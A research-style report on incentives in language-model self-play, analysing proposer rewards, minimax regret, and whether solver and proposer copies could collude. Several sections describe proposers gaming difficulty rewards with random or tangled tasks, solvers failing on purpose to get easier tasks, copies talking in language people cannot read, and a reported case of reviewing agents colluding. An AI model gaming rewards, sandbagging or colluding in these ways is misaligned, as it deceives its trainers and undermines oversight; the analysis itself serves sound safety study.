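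The proof doesn't carry over to Absolute Zero, because it requires Alice to be rewarded when Bob fails completely, and Absolute Zero's proposer gets nothing if every attempt fails. Suppose a solver always succeeds on short programs and always fails on long ones. The proposer gets zero reward for either kind, so it has no incentive to stop setting short ones. The solver already gets the maximum reward on those, so it has no incentive to change either. This is an equilibrium in which the solver can't solve long programs and is never given any. Real solvers seldom have such a sharp boundary. They usually solve some programs part of the time, and the proposer is rewarded for setting those.

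### Minimax regret

PAIRED, the maze-building method, has a guarantee based on regret. An agent's regret in a maze is the best score any policy could get there minus the agent's own score. A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all possible mazes is as small as it can be.

Dennis and colleagues give an example in which one policy scores 0 in two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A rule that compares only worst scores picks the first policy, since 0 is better than −1. But the first policy's largest regret is 100 and the second's is only 1, so minimax regret picks the second. They also prove, more generally, that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the gap between success and failure is large compared with the differences within each, then minimax regret picks such a policy.

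In PAIRED, the designer and the second agent share one reward, *A* − *P*, which is the second agent's score minus the score of the agent in training. The proof therefore treats them as a single player. The agent in training receives the negative of this reward, so the two players' rewards add up to zero. By the minimax theorem, an equilibrium policy in such a game minimises the opponent's best possible reward. The designer and the second agent can choose any maze and play it perfectly, so their best possible reward is the largest regret of the agent in training. That agent's equilibrium policy must therefore minimise its largest regret, which is the definition of a minimax regret policy.

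The designer earns nothing from an unsolvable maze, because every policy fails there, so regret is zero. Among solvable mazes, its best choice is the easiest one that the agent in training can't yet solve. In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the goal scored 1 − 0.9*M*/*T*, where *M* was the number of steps it took and *T* was the limit. With a limit of 250 steps, a second agent scores 0.91 on a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.64 on one it solves in 100. If the agent in training fails both mazes, the designer earns more from the shorter one.

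All of this assumes that the designer and the second agent choose their policies together. If they choose separately, the three learners can get stuck. Suppose the designer builds only mazes with no exit, and neither agent has learned to reach an exit in any maze. The agents can't improve, because they never see a solvable maze. The designer can't gain by adding an exit, because both agents would still fail to reach it. No learner can do better by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It would end only if the designer added an exit and the second agent learned to reach it at the same time.

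Dennis and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for learners that don't coordinate. In any equilibrium, the agent in training scores at least as well as the second agent in every maze. The agent in training could always copy the second agent, so the gap *A* − *P* can't be positive in the maze that the designer chose. Since the designer chose the maze with the largest gap, the gap can't be positive in any other maze either. The value of this guarantee depends entirely on how good the second agent is. If both agents perform alike in every maze, the designer's reward is always zero and gives it no reason to prefer one maze to another.

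Dennis and colleagues worried that the second agent might stop improving and hold the designer back. They tried drawing agents from a population, and also letting whichever of two agents was doing better serve as the second agent. Both versions produced simpler mazes than ordinary PAIRED and did worse on new test mazes. In both, the second agent's identity keeps changing, so the designer can't coordinate with it. Dennis and colleagues take the results as tentative evidence that coordination matters.

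### When the largest regret can't be reduced

An agent can reach the lowest possible worst-case regret and still be bad at most tasks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) explains how, using a T-shaped maze. The goal is on the left in one version and on the right in the other, and the agent can't tell them apart. It scores 1 if it turns the right way and −1 if it turns the wrong way. The best it can do is choose at random, for an average score of 0. Its regret is then 1 in both versions, and more training can't lower it.

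Suppose the designer can also build ordinary mazes, where the top score is 0.9 and failure scores 0. An agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9. A designer that maximises regret will therefore set each T-maze half the time and never build an ordinary maze. The agent satisfies the definition of minimax regret without learning to solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

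One test used a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The correct lever scores 1 and any other scores −1. The designer can show the agent which lever is correct or hide it, and hiding it makes the scores ten times as large. An agent that guesses at random averages about −9.7 in the hidden version, where the best possible score is 10, so its regret is about 19.7. In the visible version, its regret can't be more than 2. A method that favoured high-regret levels trained the agent almost entirely on the hidden version. There, the agent guessed correctly about one time in 64, which is the best possible rate. But it did badly in the visible version, because it had hardly trained on it.

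Beukman and colleagues propose solving a series of regret games. When the agent can't lower its worst regret, the method sets aside the levels where that regret occurs, fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise in them, and trains on the remaining levels. In theory, each new round keeps the earlier guarantee, and the largest regret among the remaining levels does not rise. With a simplified version of this method, the agent always chose the correct lever when it was visible.

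The remedy only works for levels that the agent can tell apart from those already set aside. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to expose the problem, and they acknowledge that it has caused little trouble on many earlier benchmarks. Often one policy can do well on every level, so all regret is reducible. Existing methods also estimate regret imperfectly, which makes them less likely to concentrate on levels where it can't be reduced.

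### The best difficulty to aim for

Most language-model systems have only one solver and base the proposer's reward on its solve rate. Absolute Zero's proposer earns the most when exactly one attempt succeeds, but it can only choose a task with some true success probability *p*, and chance decides how many of the *G* attempts succeed. Its expected reward, as before, is

$$R(p) = 1 - p - (1-p)^G.$$

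A harder task raises 1 − *p*, the expected failure rate, but also makes it more likely that every attempt fails and the proposer earns nothing. The best balance is where the derivative is zero:

$$-1 + G(1-p)^{G-1} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^* = 1 - G^{-1/(G-1)}.$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is the only maximum. The table gives the best target for different numbers of attempts. The last column shows learnability, which peaks at 0.25 when the solver succeeds half the time.

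| Attempts (*G*) | Best *p* for the proposer | Expected reward | Chance that every attempt fails | Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 16% | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 9% | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 3% | 0.09 |

With eight attempts, a proposer that aimed for one success by setting tasks with *p* = 1/8 would average a reward of 0.53, because all eight attempts would fail about a third of the time. Much easier tasks, with *p* = 0.4, would raise the average to 0.58.

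More attempts give a better estimate of *p*, but they also make it safer for the proposer to set very hard tasks. With 32 attempts, the tasks that maximise the proposer's expected reward have less than half the learnability of a task solved half the time. PAIRED's designer has the same expected reward as this proposer when its two agents are equally good, so with four attempts per agent it would aim for mazes that each agent solves 37% of the time.

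The bug-injector in Self-play SWE-RL has the same best target. Its reward for a valid bug is 1 − (1 + α)*s*, or −α if no attempt succeeds, where α sets the size of the penalty. The expected reward is

$$1 - (1+\alpha)p - (1+\alpha)(1-p)^G = (1+\alpha)\,R(p) - \alpha.$$

This is Absolute Zero's expected reward multiplied by 1 + α, with α then subtracted. Neither change moves the peak, so the best *p* for eight attempts is 0.26, whatever the penalty. Wei and colleagues put the optimum at around 0.2, but the difference hardly matters because the curve is almost flat near its peak. With their α of 0.8, the expected reward is 0.34 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.37 at the exact optimum.

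The penalty can still matter when the injector risks writing an invalid bug, which earns −1 whatever α is. If harder bugs are more often invalid, the injector may do best by writing bugs somewhat easier than the formula suggests.

Wei and colleagues compare this reward with a family of smooth ones, *s*<sup>a</sup>(1 − *s*)<sup>b</sup>. With many attempts, the best target for these rewards is close to *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are both 1, the expected reward is (1 − 1/*G*)*p*(1 − *p*), so the proposer does best when *p* is exactly one half, however many attempts the solver makes. A designer who wants the solver to succeed about half the time could therefore use this reward to avoid the drift towards harder tasks.

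Absolute Zero's reward also favours tasks of uniform difficulty. With eight attempts per task, a proposer that sets half its tasks at *p* = 0.05 and half at *p* = 0.45 earns an average reward of 0.41. It would earn 0.65 if it set every task at the average, *p* = 0.25. The reward does not depend on whether the tasks differ in any other way, so a proposer with one reliable source of tasks at the right difficulty earns nothing extra by finding another.

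### Proposers that stop the solver from learning

Wei and colleagues conclude that, with such a reward, a sufficiently intelligent proposer could keep its own reward at the maximum while the solver learned nothing useful. They describe two ways to do this.

One strategy for the proposer is to build chance into the task. If it writes the test that marks the solver's answers, it could write one that passes at random about a quarter of the time, whatever the solver submits. The solve rate would then stay near the proposer's ideal, and nothing the solver learned could change it.

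Requiring tests to give consistent results doesn't fully solve this. A test could always give the same verdict to identical answers, but base that verdict on meaningless details of the text. As long as the solver's attempts differed, the verdicts would still be random from its point of view. Even if the proposer had no control over the tests, it could put the unpredictable behaviour into the program itself, and make the code so tangled that the solver could never find and remove it.

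Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. They add that the tangled-code version doesn't strictly qualify, because the solver could lower the proposer's reward by making the program fail more often. The solver has no incentive to do so, since that would lower its own reward too.

Absolute Zero's proposer has less freedom, because the task filter rejects random programs and the interpreter supplies the correct answer. But it could still propose tasks that force the solver to guess. Suppose a program returns one of four values after a long, scrambled calculation that the solver can't follow. If the solver guesses each value equally often, it is right a quarter of the time, and the proposer's expected reward is almost exactly its maximum. In this case, though, a solver that became good enough to trace the program could answer correctly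 without guessing.

The other strategy, which does not rely on chance, is for a "tunnel-vision" proposer to find one feature that controls difficulty and keep adjusting it. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the proposer makes the numbers longer as the solver improves. No solver can multiply numbers of unlimited length, so the proposer can always restore its target solve rate, and the solver trains only on multiplication. They note that this strategy also works in more restricted settings, including Absolute Zero.

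The proposer can also chain several problems and count the answer as correct only if every part is. If the solver gets each part right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 4 has a success rate of 24%. If the solver improves to 90%, the proposer can lengthen the chain to 13, which brings the success rate back to 25%. The solver has become much better at these problems, but its reward is about the same, and it has had no practice at anything else.

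Chess programs have no such problem. A program that plays itself gets stronger the more thoroughly it explores the game, so its designers want as much optimisation as they can get. For proposers and solvers, Wei and colleagues recommend the opposite, which is to stop well before the proposer finds its best strategy. They suggest three precautions:

- Base the proposer's tasks on large and varied real-world data, such as code repositories or documents.
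- Keep the proposer close to the behaviour that its original instructions produce. It can still learn to write valid tasks and to judge difficulty better.
- Don't use self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human language, because two copies could communicate well in a language that people don't understand.

The precautions limit how well the proposer optimises the reward formula, without changing the formula itself. Wei and colleagues also doubt that a proposer with no awareness of its own situation would find the chance-based strategy, even if it were superintelligent. The tunnel-vision strategy seems easier to reach by ordinary training, because a proposer could get there gradually by making slightly longer versions of tasks that had already earned a reward.

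### A proposer with no reward to maximise

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion about a cooperative pair. The solver is a prover, which writes formal proofs, and the proposer is a conjecturer, which suggests new theorems to prove. (In Diaz, Paull and Tacchetti (2024), in *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience*, "cooperative" has another sense, and the cooperating players are the training tasks themselves.)

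Chen and Li picture all theorems as points in a network. A line joins two theorems if any prover of the kind being trained would be about as likely to prove one as the other. A theorem counts as known if the prover's chance of proving it is at least some threshold *q*.

Training starts from theorems with known proofs. In each round, the prover trains on the current collection, and the conjecturer randomly chooses neighbours of the theorems in it. The system discards a neighbour if the prover's chance of proving it is below *q*/2. The prover keeps trying to prove each remaining neighbour until the verifier accepts a proof. These theorems and their proofs become the training material for the next round.

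The number of theorems that the prover knows grows exponentially under the following conditions:

- Training succeeds on all but a small fraction ε of the theorems in its training distribution.
- The prover's chances on neighbouring theorems never differ by more than *q*/2, so the neighbours of a known theorem are always within reach.
- The conjecturer can find the neighbours of any theorem.
- The network is infinite and connected, and each theorem has a finite number of neighbours.
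- Every finite group of theorems has plenty of links to theorems outside it. For a conjecturer that picks neighbours with equal probability, add up the number of links at each theorem in the group. At least a fraction 1/κ of that total must lead out of the group, for some fixed number κ.
- The training error ε is less than 1/(2κ²).

After *t* rounds, the number of known theorems is, with high probability, at least a constant times

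$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}.$$

For example, κ can be 2 in an infinite network with no loops where every theorem has four neighbours. The training error must then be below 12.5%. At an error of 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round, so it doubles in a little over four rounds. If κ is 5, the error must be below 2%.

The condition on links rules out the tunnel-vision case. Suppose the theorems form a single line, like multiplication problems in order of length. A group of consecutive theorems, however long, has at most two links leading out. No fixed κ works for every group, so the theorem doesn't guarantee exponential growth.

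The condition on neighbours is also demanding. It guarantees that the prover always has a reasonable chance at the next theorem, which is what a designer of self-play wants to achieve. Chen and Li illustrate it with a ring of modular arithmetic puzzles, where each answer is one more than the last. A prover that can solve one puzzle can solve the next by converting it to the previous one and adding 1 to the answer. In most of mathematics, it is much less clear which theorems are neighbours in this sense, or how a conjecturer would find them.

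The conjecturer in this theorem takes random steps and receives no reward, so it has no incentive to propose chance-based tasks or to keep the prover's success rate low. The filter sets only a minimum success rate, so theorems that the prover finds easy also pass. Chen and Li's result shows that self-play can keep expanding what a solver knows if new tasks are always within reach and lead in enough directions, but not that a proposer trained on a difficulty reward would supply such tasks.

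Even if the number of theorems a prover can prove grew exponentially, most of the new ones could be trivial variations, such as ever more complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems that lie within a few steps of those the prover can already prove. A prover whose theorems are spread across several clusters has many more new theorems within reach than one with the same number in a single cluster.

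One proposed conjecturer looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the network. For a class of networks made of dense clusters with few links between them, it provably moves between clusters faster than random steps do, and the advantage grows with the size of the clusters. This conjecturer ignores the prover's success rate and chooses theorems for where they lead, which none of the difficulty rewards takes into account.

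## Whether copies gain by going easy on each other

Two copies of a model gain nothing by going easy on each other if training scores each output by its own role's reward, one task at a time. With one partial exception, the main language-model systems work this way, even when one network plays both roles. The copies can gain by going easy if a system trains both roles on their combined reward, or if it credits an answer for what happens in later rounds.

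### Which reward trains which text

Suppose one network with weights θ plays both roles. It reads a prompt *z* and writes a task *x*, then reads *x* and writes an answer *y*. Let *A*<sub>P</sub> be the proposer's reward minus its baseline, and *A*<sub>S</sub> the solver's reward minus its own baseline. Researchers call such a difference an advantage. The usual update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_P\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid z) \;+\; A_S\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

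The proposer and solver terms update the same weights, but the proposer's advantage multiplies only the gradient from the task text, and the solver's advantage multiplies only the gradient from the answer.

A deliberately wrong answer scores 0, so the solver's advantage *A*<sub>S</sub> can't be positive, and the update usually makes that answer less likely. The proposer gains from the failure, so the shared network's total reward may rise, but the update doesn't credit that gain to the wrong answer.

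Now suppose the designer trains both outputs on the pair total. Each gradient is then multiplied by *A*<sub>P</sub> + *A*<sub>S</sub>, and the update gains two cross terms:

$$A_S\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid z) \;+\; A_P\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The copies can go easy on each other in two ways. The left term makes a task more likely when the solver does well on it, which pushes the proposer towards easy tasks. The right term makes an answer more likely when the proposer gets a high reward, which can push the solver towards failure.

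The reward formulas determine whether the cross terms are strong enough to matter. R-Zero's challenger reward, for example, peaks at a solve rate of one half. If a solver that can always answer a question correctly gets all eight attempts right, the challenger earns 0 and the solver averages 1. If it gets one wrong, the challenger earns 0.25 and the solver averages 0.875, so the total rises from 1 to 1.125. Training on the total would favour the occasional wrong answer, while training on the solver's own reward discourages it, because a wrong answer scores 0 in a group that averages 0.875.

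With Absolute Zero's formula, the result depends on λ, the weight on the solver's reward. For a task solved at least once, the weighted total is

$$(1 - s) + \lambda s = 1 - (1-\lambda)s.$$

If λ is 1, the total doesn't change with the solve rate, so the pair gains nothing from deliberate failure. It also gains nothing from harder tasks, so the proposer no longer has an incentive to set them. If λ is 0.5, eight successes in eight attempts give a total of 0.5 and one success gives 0.94, so the pair does best if the solver deliberately fails seven attempts. If λ is above 1, the pair does best with tasks that the solver always gets right.

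Even rewarding both roles jointly might not produce deliberate failure, because GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same task. In the R-Zero example with one wrong answer, adding the challenger's 0.25 to every answer's reward gives 1.25 for each right answer and 0.25 for the wrong one. The group average also rises by 0.25, so the wrong answer is still 0.875 below it. If all eight answers received the pair's total reward, their rewards would be identical and the solver would learn nothing from the task. Deliberate failure is reinforced only if answers receive the pair's total and the baseline comes from elsewhere, such as other tasks in the batch.

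### How existing systems assign credit

The objective that Zhao and colleagues write down for Absolute Zero is a weighted pair total. Because the proposer's reward depends on the solver's answers, and both come from the same weights, the full derivative of this objective would contain both cross terms. Their training algorithm leaves them out. It computes each output's advantage as

$$A_{\text{task, role}} = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}},$$

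where *r* is the output's own reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards for the same role and task type. Three task types and two roles make six separate baselines. The algorithm compares a solver's answer only with other solver answers, and the proposer's reward has no effect on the answer's advantage.

Self-play SWE-RL also trains one shared network on separate rewards, and a repair attempt's reward depends only on whether it succeeds. Wei and colleagues use the reinforcement learning algorithm of Code World Model, the 32-billion-parameter coding model they start from, but don't give its advantage formula or exact baseline.

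Language Self-Play adds the two roles' losses, not their rewards. The challenger's loss contains only the probability of the instruction, and the solver's loss contains only the probability of the answers, so their sum has no cross terms.

The partial exception is the quality grade that Kuba and colleagues add to both rewards. The challenger gets credit for the quality of the solver's answers, which works like the cross term that favours easy tasks. No matching term favours bad answers, because the solver receives no share of the challenger's reward for difficulty. The solver would also lose quality points for a deliberately bad answer.

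Lu and colleagues replaced Search Self-play's cooperative objective, which gives the proposer credit for the solver's success, with a filter. If they had kept that objective, Search Self-play would have been another exception.

More recent work keeps the same separation. In *CompassPlay*, the verifier's verdict is the solver's only reward, including in the coding experiments, where the roles share weights. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a study of why self-play training sometimes breaks down, defines separate objectives for the roles in an Absolute Zero-style system. The solver maximises its reward on tasks in the training pool, and the proposer maximises the difficulty of those tasks for the current solver.

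### What copies learn in a prisoner's dilemma

Some indirect evidence suggests that knowing the other player is a copy doesn't overcome this kind of credit. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a large language model, on prisoner's dilemmas and told it in the prompt that the other player was the same model. Each player earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and the other lost 1.

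Training graded each response by its average score against the other 15 responses in its group. If a fraction *c* of those 15 cooperated, cooperating earned 2*c* − 1 on average and defecting earned 2*c*. Defecting always earned one point more, so training reinforced it, even though a group of cooperators would have outscored a group of defectors. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes, as the correct decision theory. The researchers designed the game to show this effect with few resources, and neither player sets tasks for the other, so the result is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in self-play.

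A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out an exception. If the two copies also shared the same random numbers, they would always make the same choice. Each would then earn 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, so training would reinforce cooperation. This exception does not apply to a proposer and solver, because they respond to different prompts and produce different kinds of text.

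### Habits that carry over between roles

Separate credit doesn't keep the roles fully apart when they share weights. An update that makes a task more likely also shifts the probabilities of answers. For a small step of size η, the proposer's part of the update changes the log-probability of an answer *y* by about

$$\eta\, A_P\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

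The dot product is large if writing the task and writing the answer depend on the weights in similar ways. For example, if a proposer earns high rewards for programs with many nested loops, the solver may also start to write more nested loops when it has to write a program.

Such spillover can help or hurt either role. The dot product does not depend on whether the change in the solver benefits the proposer, so there is no general reason to expect carried-over habits to produce cooperation. If a carried-over habit made the solver fail more often, the solver's own updates would counteract it whenever some attempts succeeded and others failed.

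Wei and colleagues trained one version of their model only to inject bugs, and it got worse at repairing software. They attribute this to a lack of repair practice, but that would more naturally explain a failure to improve than a decline. Training the model to delete code and weaken tests may itself have done some damage. In a full self-play run, such damage would lower the solve rate and could raise the injector's reward, so it could look like the solver was going easy on the injector.

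In Absolute Zero, training the proposer as well as the solver raised the average benchmark score only from 45.4 to 46.8. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the gain may have been small because of task interference, in which learning one job disturbs another.

### Failing now to get easier tasks later

So far, this report has considered each task separately. Over several rounds, a solver might have a different incentive to fail, because the proposer may respond to a low solve rate by setting easier tasks.

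Whether this would work depends on how the proposer adjusts. Consider a simple proposer that moves one level up after every success and one level down after every failure, with no highest or lowest level. Each success adds 1 to the level and each failure subtracts 1, so

$$\text{successes} - \text{failures} = \text{final level} - \text{starting level}.$$

The number of rounds is fixed, so the solver's total successes depend only on where it finishes. It can't finish higher by failing on purpose.

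Suppose a solver can do every task up to level 7 and none above it. It starts at level 5 and plays ten rounds. The table compares a solver that always tries with one that deliberately fails the first three rounds.

| Round | Always tries | Fails the first three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 5, succeeds | level 5, fails |
| 2 | level 6, succeeds | level 4, fails |
| 3 | level 7, succeeds | level 3, fails |
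| 4 | level 8, fails | level 2, succeeds |
| 5 | level 7, succeeds | level 3, succeeds |
| 6 | level 8, fails | level 4, succeeds |
| 7 | level 7, succeeds | level 5, succeeds |
| 8 | level 8, fails | level 6, succeeds |
| 9 | level 7, succeeds | level 7, succeeds |
| 10 | level 8, fails | level 8, fails |
| Successes | 6 | 6 |

Both solvers finish at level 7, two levels above where they started, with six successes and four failures each. Failing early gives the solver a run of easy tasks, but its successes on them only make up for the levels it lost. If it deliberately failed five rounds, it would have only five left in which to succeed.

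The result also holds when success is partly luck, provided that harder levels are never easier to pass and that failing doesn't make the solver more skilled. If two equally skilled solvers start at the same level and have the same luck in each round, but one sometimes fails on purpose, their levels always differ by an even number. Neither can therefore overtake the other without first reaching the same level. Whenever they are at the same level, the one that always tries does at least as well as the other. It therefore never falls behind, and finishes with at least as many successes.

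Lowering the difficulty by more levels after a failure makes the problems easier for the solver but gives it little reason to fail deliberately. If the proposer lowers the difficulty three levels after each failure and raises it one level after each success, a solver that stays around the same level must succeed three times for every failure. Its long-run success rate is therefore about 75%, whether or not it fails some problems deliberately.

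A solver does gain by failing deliberately when the proposer measures it once and then stops adjusting. Suppose the first of ten rounds is a test that the solver can pass. If it passes, the proposer fills the other nine rounds with tasks that the solver gets right half the time. If it fails, the proposer fills them with tasks that the solver always gets right. The expected total is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 successes if the solver passes the test and 0 + 9 = 9 if it fails.

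More generally, suppose the difficulty stays fixed for *m* rounds after the test, and the solver's success rate is *q*<sub>easy</sub> if it fails the test and *q*<sub>hard</sub> if it passes. Failing costs one success at once, so it pays when

$$m\,(q_{\text{easy}} - q_{\text{hard}}) > 1.$$

In this example, the success rates differ by 0.5, so the solver gains by failing the test if the difficulty stays fixed for more than two rounds. If the proposer repeated the test every ten rounds, the solver could gain by failing it each time.

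Some real systems hold difficulty fixed for a while. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains agents on long tasks made of several subtasks. Like R-Zero, it alternates between training the proposer and training the solver, and it estimates each task's solve rate from eight attempts by a frozen solver. The solver then trains on the pool of proposed tasks, so a low measured solve rate could make its training easier for the whole of its next turn.

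But the solver gets no reward for the attempts that measure its solve rate, and it trains on fresh attempts, so no answer that affects the proposer's reward also updates the solver. The solver could learn to fail the measured attempts only if training credited those failures with its later successes, and neither system does this.

Self-play SWE-RL gives the solver a different opportunity, because the system can turn a failed repair into a new bug for the solver to fix. Suppose the solver could repair the original bug but instead leaves one small, obvious mistake. It earns −1. If it then fixes the new bug in all eight of its attempts, it earns another 8, for a total of 7 instead of the 1 it would have earned by repairing the original bug. Under GRPO, though, the first attempt would still count as a failure, and eight successes out of eight would produce no update. Wei and colleagues also don't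 turn failed repairs of these new bugs into further bugs, so the solver couldn't repeat the trick indefinitely.

In Plappert and colleagues' robot-arm game, Bob, the solver, gets no more turns in an episode after his first failure. He therefore couldn't gain by failing early to get easier goals later in the episode, even if training gave him credit for the whole episode.

### The ratchet effect in economics

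Economists have studied the same temptation in factories and offices. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, says that economic planners almost universally use current performance to set future targets. A firm that does well earns more now but can expect harder targets later, so it must weigh the two. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, call it the "ratchet effect" when firms underproduce to avoid demanding targets in future.

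In the model, a planner and a firm deal with each other over two periods. Only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. Because a productive firm could always imitate an unproductive one, the planner must let it keep some profit. But if its first-period output reveals that it is productive, the planner can set second-period pay to eliminate this profit. The firm may therefore produce less than it could in the first period. To get the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to pay more per unit of output in the first period than would be best if there were only one period.

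In self-play, the solver corresponds to the firm, the proposer to the planner, and task difficulty to the target. Freixas and colleagues stress that planners usually don't commit in advance to a rule for revising targets. The one-level-up, one-level-down proposer does follow such a rule, and the rule makes deliberate failure useless. A learned proposer is more like the planner in their model, because the training code fixes the proposer's reward but not how sharply it will raise difficulty after a success.

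Self-play also differs from the case of a firm and its planner in two large ways. A firm's managers remember last year and plan for next year, while a solver that trains on one answer at a time has no incentive to give up reward now for reward later. And a planner wants output, but a proposer with a difficulty reward gets more reward when the solver fails, as long as the solver doesn't fail every time.

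The evidence for ratchet effects among people is mixed. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial effects in experiments without labour market competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

*The Ratchet Effect*, an analysis of nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found that targets did rise after good performance. But managers who had performed well tended to find their next target less difficult, so it rejects the ratchet hypothesis. A higher target isn't necessarily harder for someone who has also become more capable. Likewise, if a solver's skill grows as fast as the difficulty of its tasks, success now doesn't make later tasks harder for it.

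### Incentives that training hides

A solver that fails in order to get easier tasks changes its own future inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning systems do this. In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner still wouldn't learn that behaviour with enough capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the rewards stay the same.

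One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating costs the agent half a point now and gives it one extra point in the next round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting scores half a point more in the current round, whatever the agent did before. Cooperating is like failing a task on purpose when the proposer will then set easier ones, because it lowers the agent's reward now and raises it later.

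Krueger and colleagues trained agents with policy gradient, counting only the reward from the current round. The agents learned to defect, so the incentive to cooperate stayed hidden. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that had recently cooperated was collecting the benefits when the outer loop compared scores, so it was less likely to be replaced.

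Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes led to cooperation without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it had mostly cooperated in the round before too, which raised its score. The agent therefore credited its current action with higher scores that were due to the previous one.

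These results suggest how a self-play system could accidentally reward deliberate failure. Suppose a developer runs many self-play experiments and keeps copying the ones with the highest solve rates. A run whose early failures led to easy tasks could score well and be copied, even though each failure lowered that run's reward at the time. Selecting runs by their scores on a fixed outside test would remove this advantage, because easy self-set tasks don't raise those scores.

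Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates agents among copies of the environment so that another agent benefits from each sacrifice. In most of the prisoner's dilemma tests, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and very frequent selection. It did not work well in their simulation of a news recommendation system. The equivalent in self-play would be to rotate solvers among several proposers.

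More speculatively, chat models might learn to "seed" mistakes, making small errors in one reply so that they can earn reward by correcting them in the next. Training that scores only the final reply doesn't reward the earlier mistake, but repeated rounds could still favour the habit if the model wrote some of the conversations used in later rounds. If replies with minor errors passed the quality filter, later prompts would contain more errors, and a tendency to correct them would earn more reward. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the argument depends on judges rating a corrected mistake highly enough compared with an answer that was right from the start.

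### A proposer that looks ahead

A proposer's tasks also affect its later rewards, because they train the solver. In ordinary self-play, the proposer receives a separate reward for each task, with no credit for the task's effect on later rounds. For a far-sighted proposer, trained on the sum of its rewards over many rounds, the total would also depend on what its tasks teach the solver.

A far-sighted proposer rewarded for difficulty would often prefer to teach the solver nothing. Suppose it knows three kinds of task at the ideal difficulty for eight attempts, each worth an expected 0.65 per round, and the solver masters each kind after one round of practice. The proposer earns 1.95 over three rounds and then runs out of these tasks. Suppose it also knows one kind of task that the solver can only guess at, with the same success rate. Setting that task for ten rounds earns 6.5. A proposer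 that counts only the current round has no preference between these tasks at the start, while a far-sighted one chooses the guessing task every time.

The conflict is milder if the proposer can always invent harder tasks, such as longer multiplications, because it then loses nothing when the solver improves. The proposer benefits from a weak solver when harder tasks are difficult to write or more likely to fail the validity checks.

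Under a progress reward, which rewards the proposer for the solver's improvement, the proposer gains nothing from a solver that never learns, but it can gain more from one that forgets than from one that remembers. Suppose there are two topics, and the solver starts with a success rate of 0.2 on each. One round of practice on a topic raises its success rate there to 0.8, but returns its rate on the other topic to 0.2. If the reward is the improvement on the topic just practised, the proposer can alternate between the two and earn 0.6 every round, or 6 over ten rounds. If the solver remembered both topics, the proposer would earn 0.6 only once for each, for a total of 1.2.

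The designer can fix this by measuring both topics every round and subtracting any losses from the proposer's reward. The proposer's total reward then equals the solver's final score minus its starting score. With the forgetful solver, the proposer earns 0.6 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because each later gain is cancelled by a loss. With the solver that remembers, the proposer still earns 1.2, so it now does better by teaching things that last.

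This only works if the measurements cover everything the solver might forget. A proposer rewarded only for progress on each new task could still gain from relearning. The gains and losses also no longer cancel exactly if the proposer values early rewards more than later ones, since the reward for improvement now could then outweigh an equal penalty for forgetting later.

### Searching for real cases

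Searches of the preprint literature up to November 2026 found no report of a proposer and solver learning to go easy on each other. That fits how these systems assign credit, but it is weak evidence that the behaviour never occurs, because deliberate and genuine failures both appear in the training data as wrong answers. To tell them apart, researchers would need to show that the same network could solve the task under other conditions, such as a different prompt.

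The closest reported case involves roles other than proposer and solver. In *PROVE* (2026), two agents each work on a task and review the other's work, and both roles use the same weights. Before *PROVE*'s corrective training, agents knew the rule for reviewing work but stopped following it as the interaction went on. An agent that rejected its partner's work sometimes received feedback contradicting the rejection, and it gave in after two such contradictions on average. *PROVE* calls the result collusion and traces it to agents' appeals to rewards from earlier episodes.

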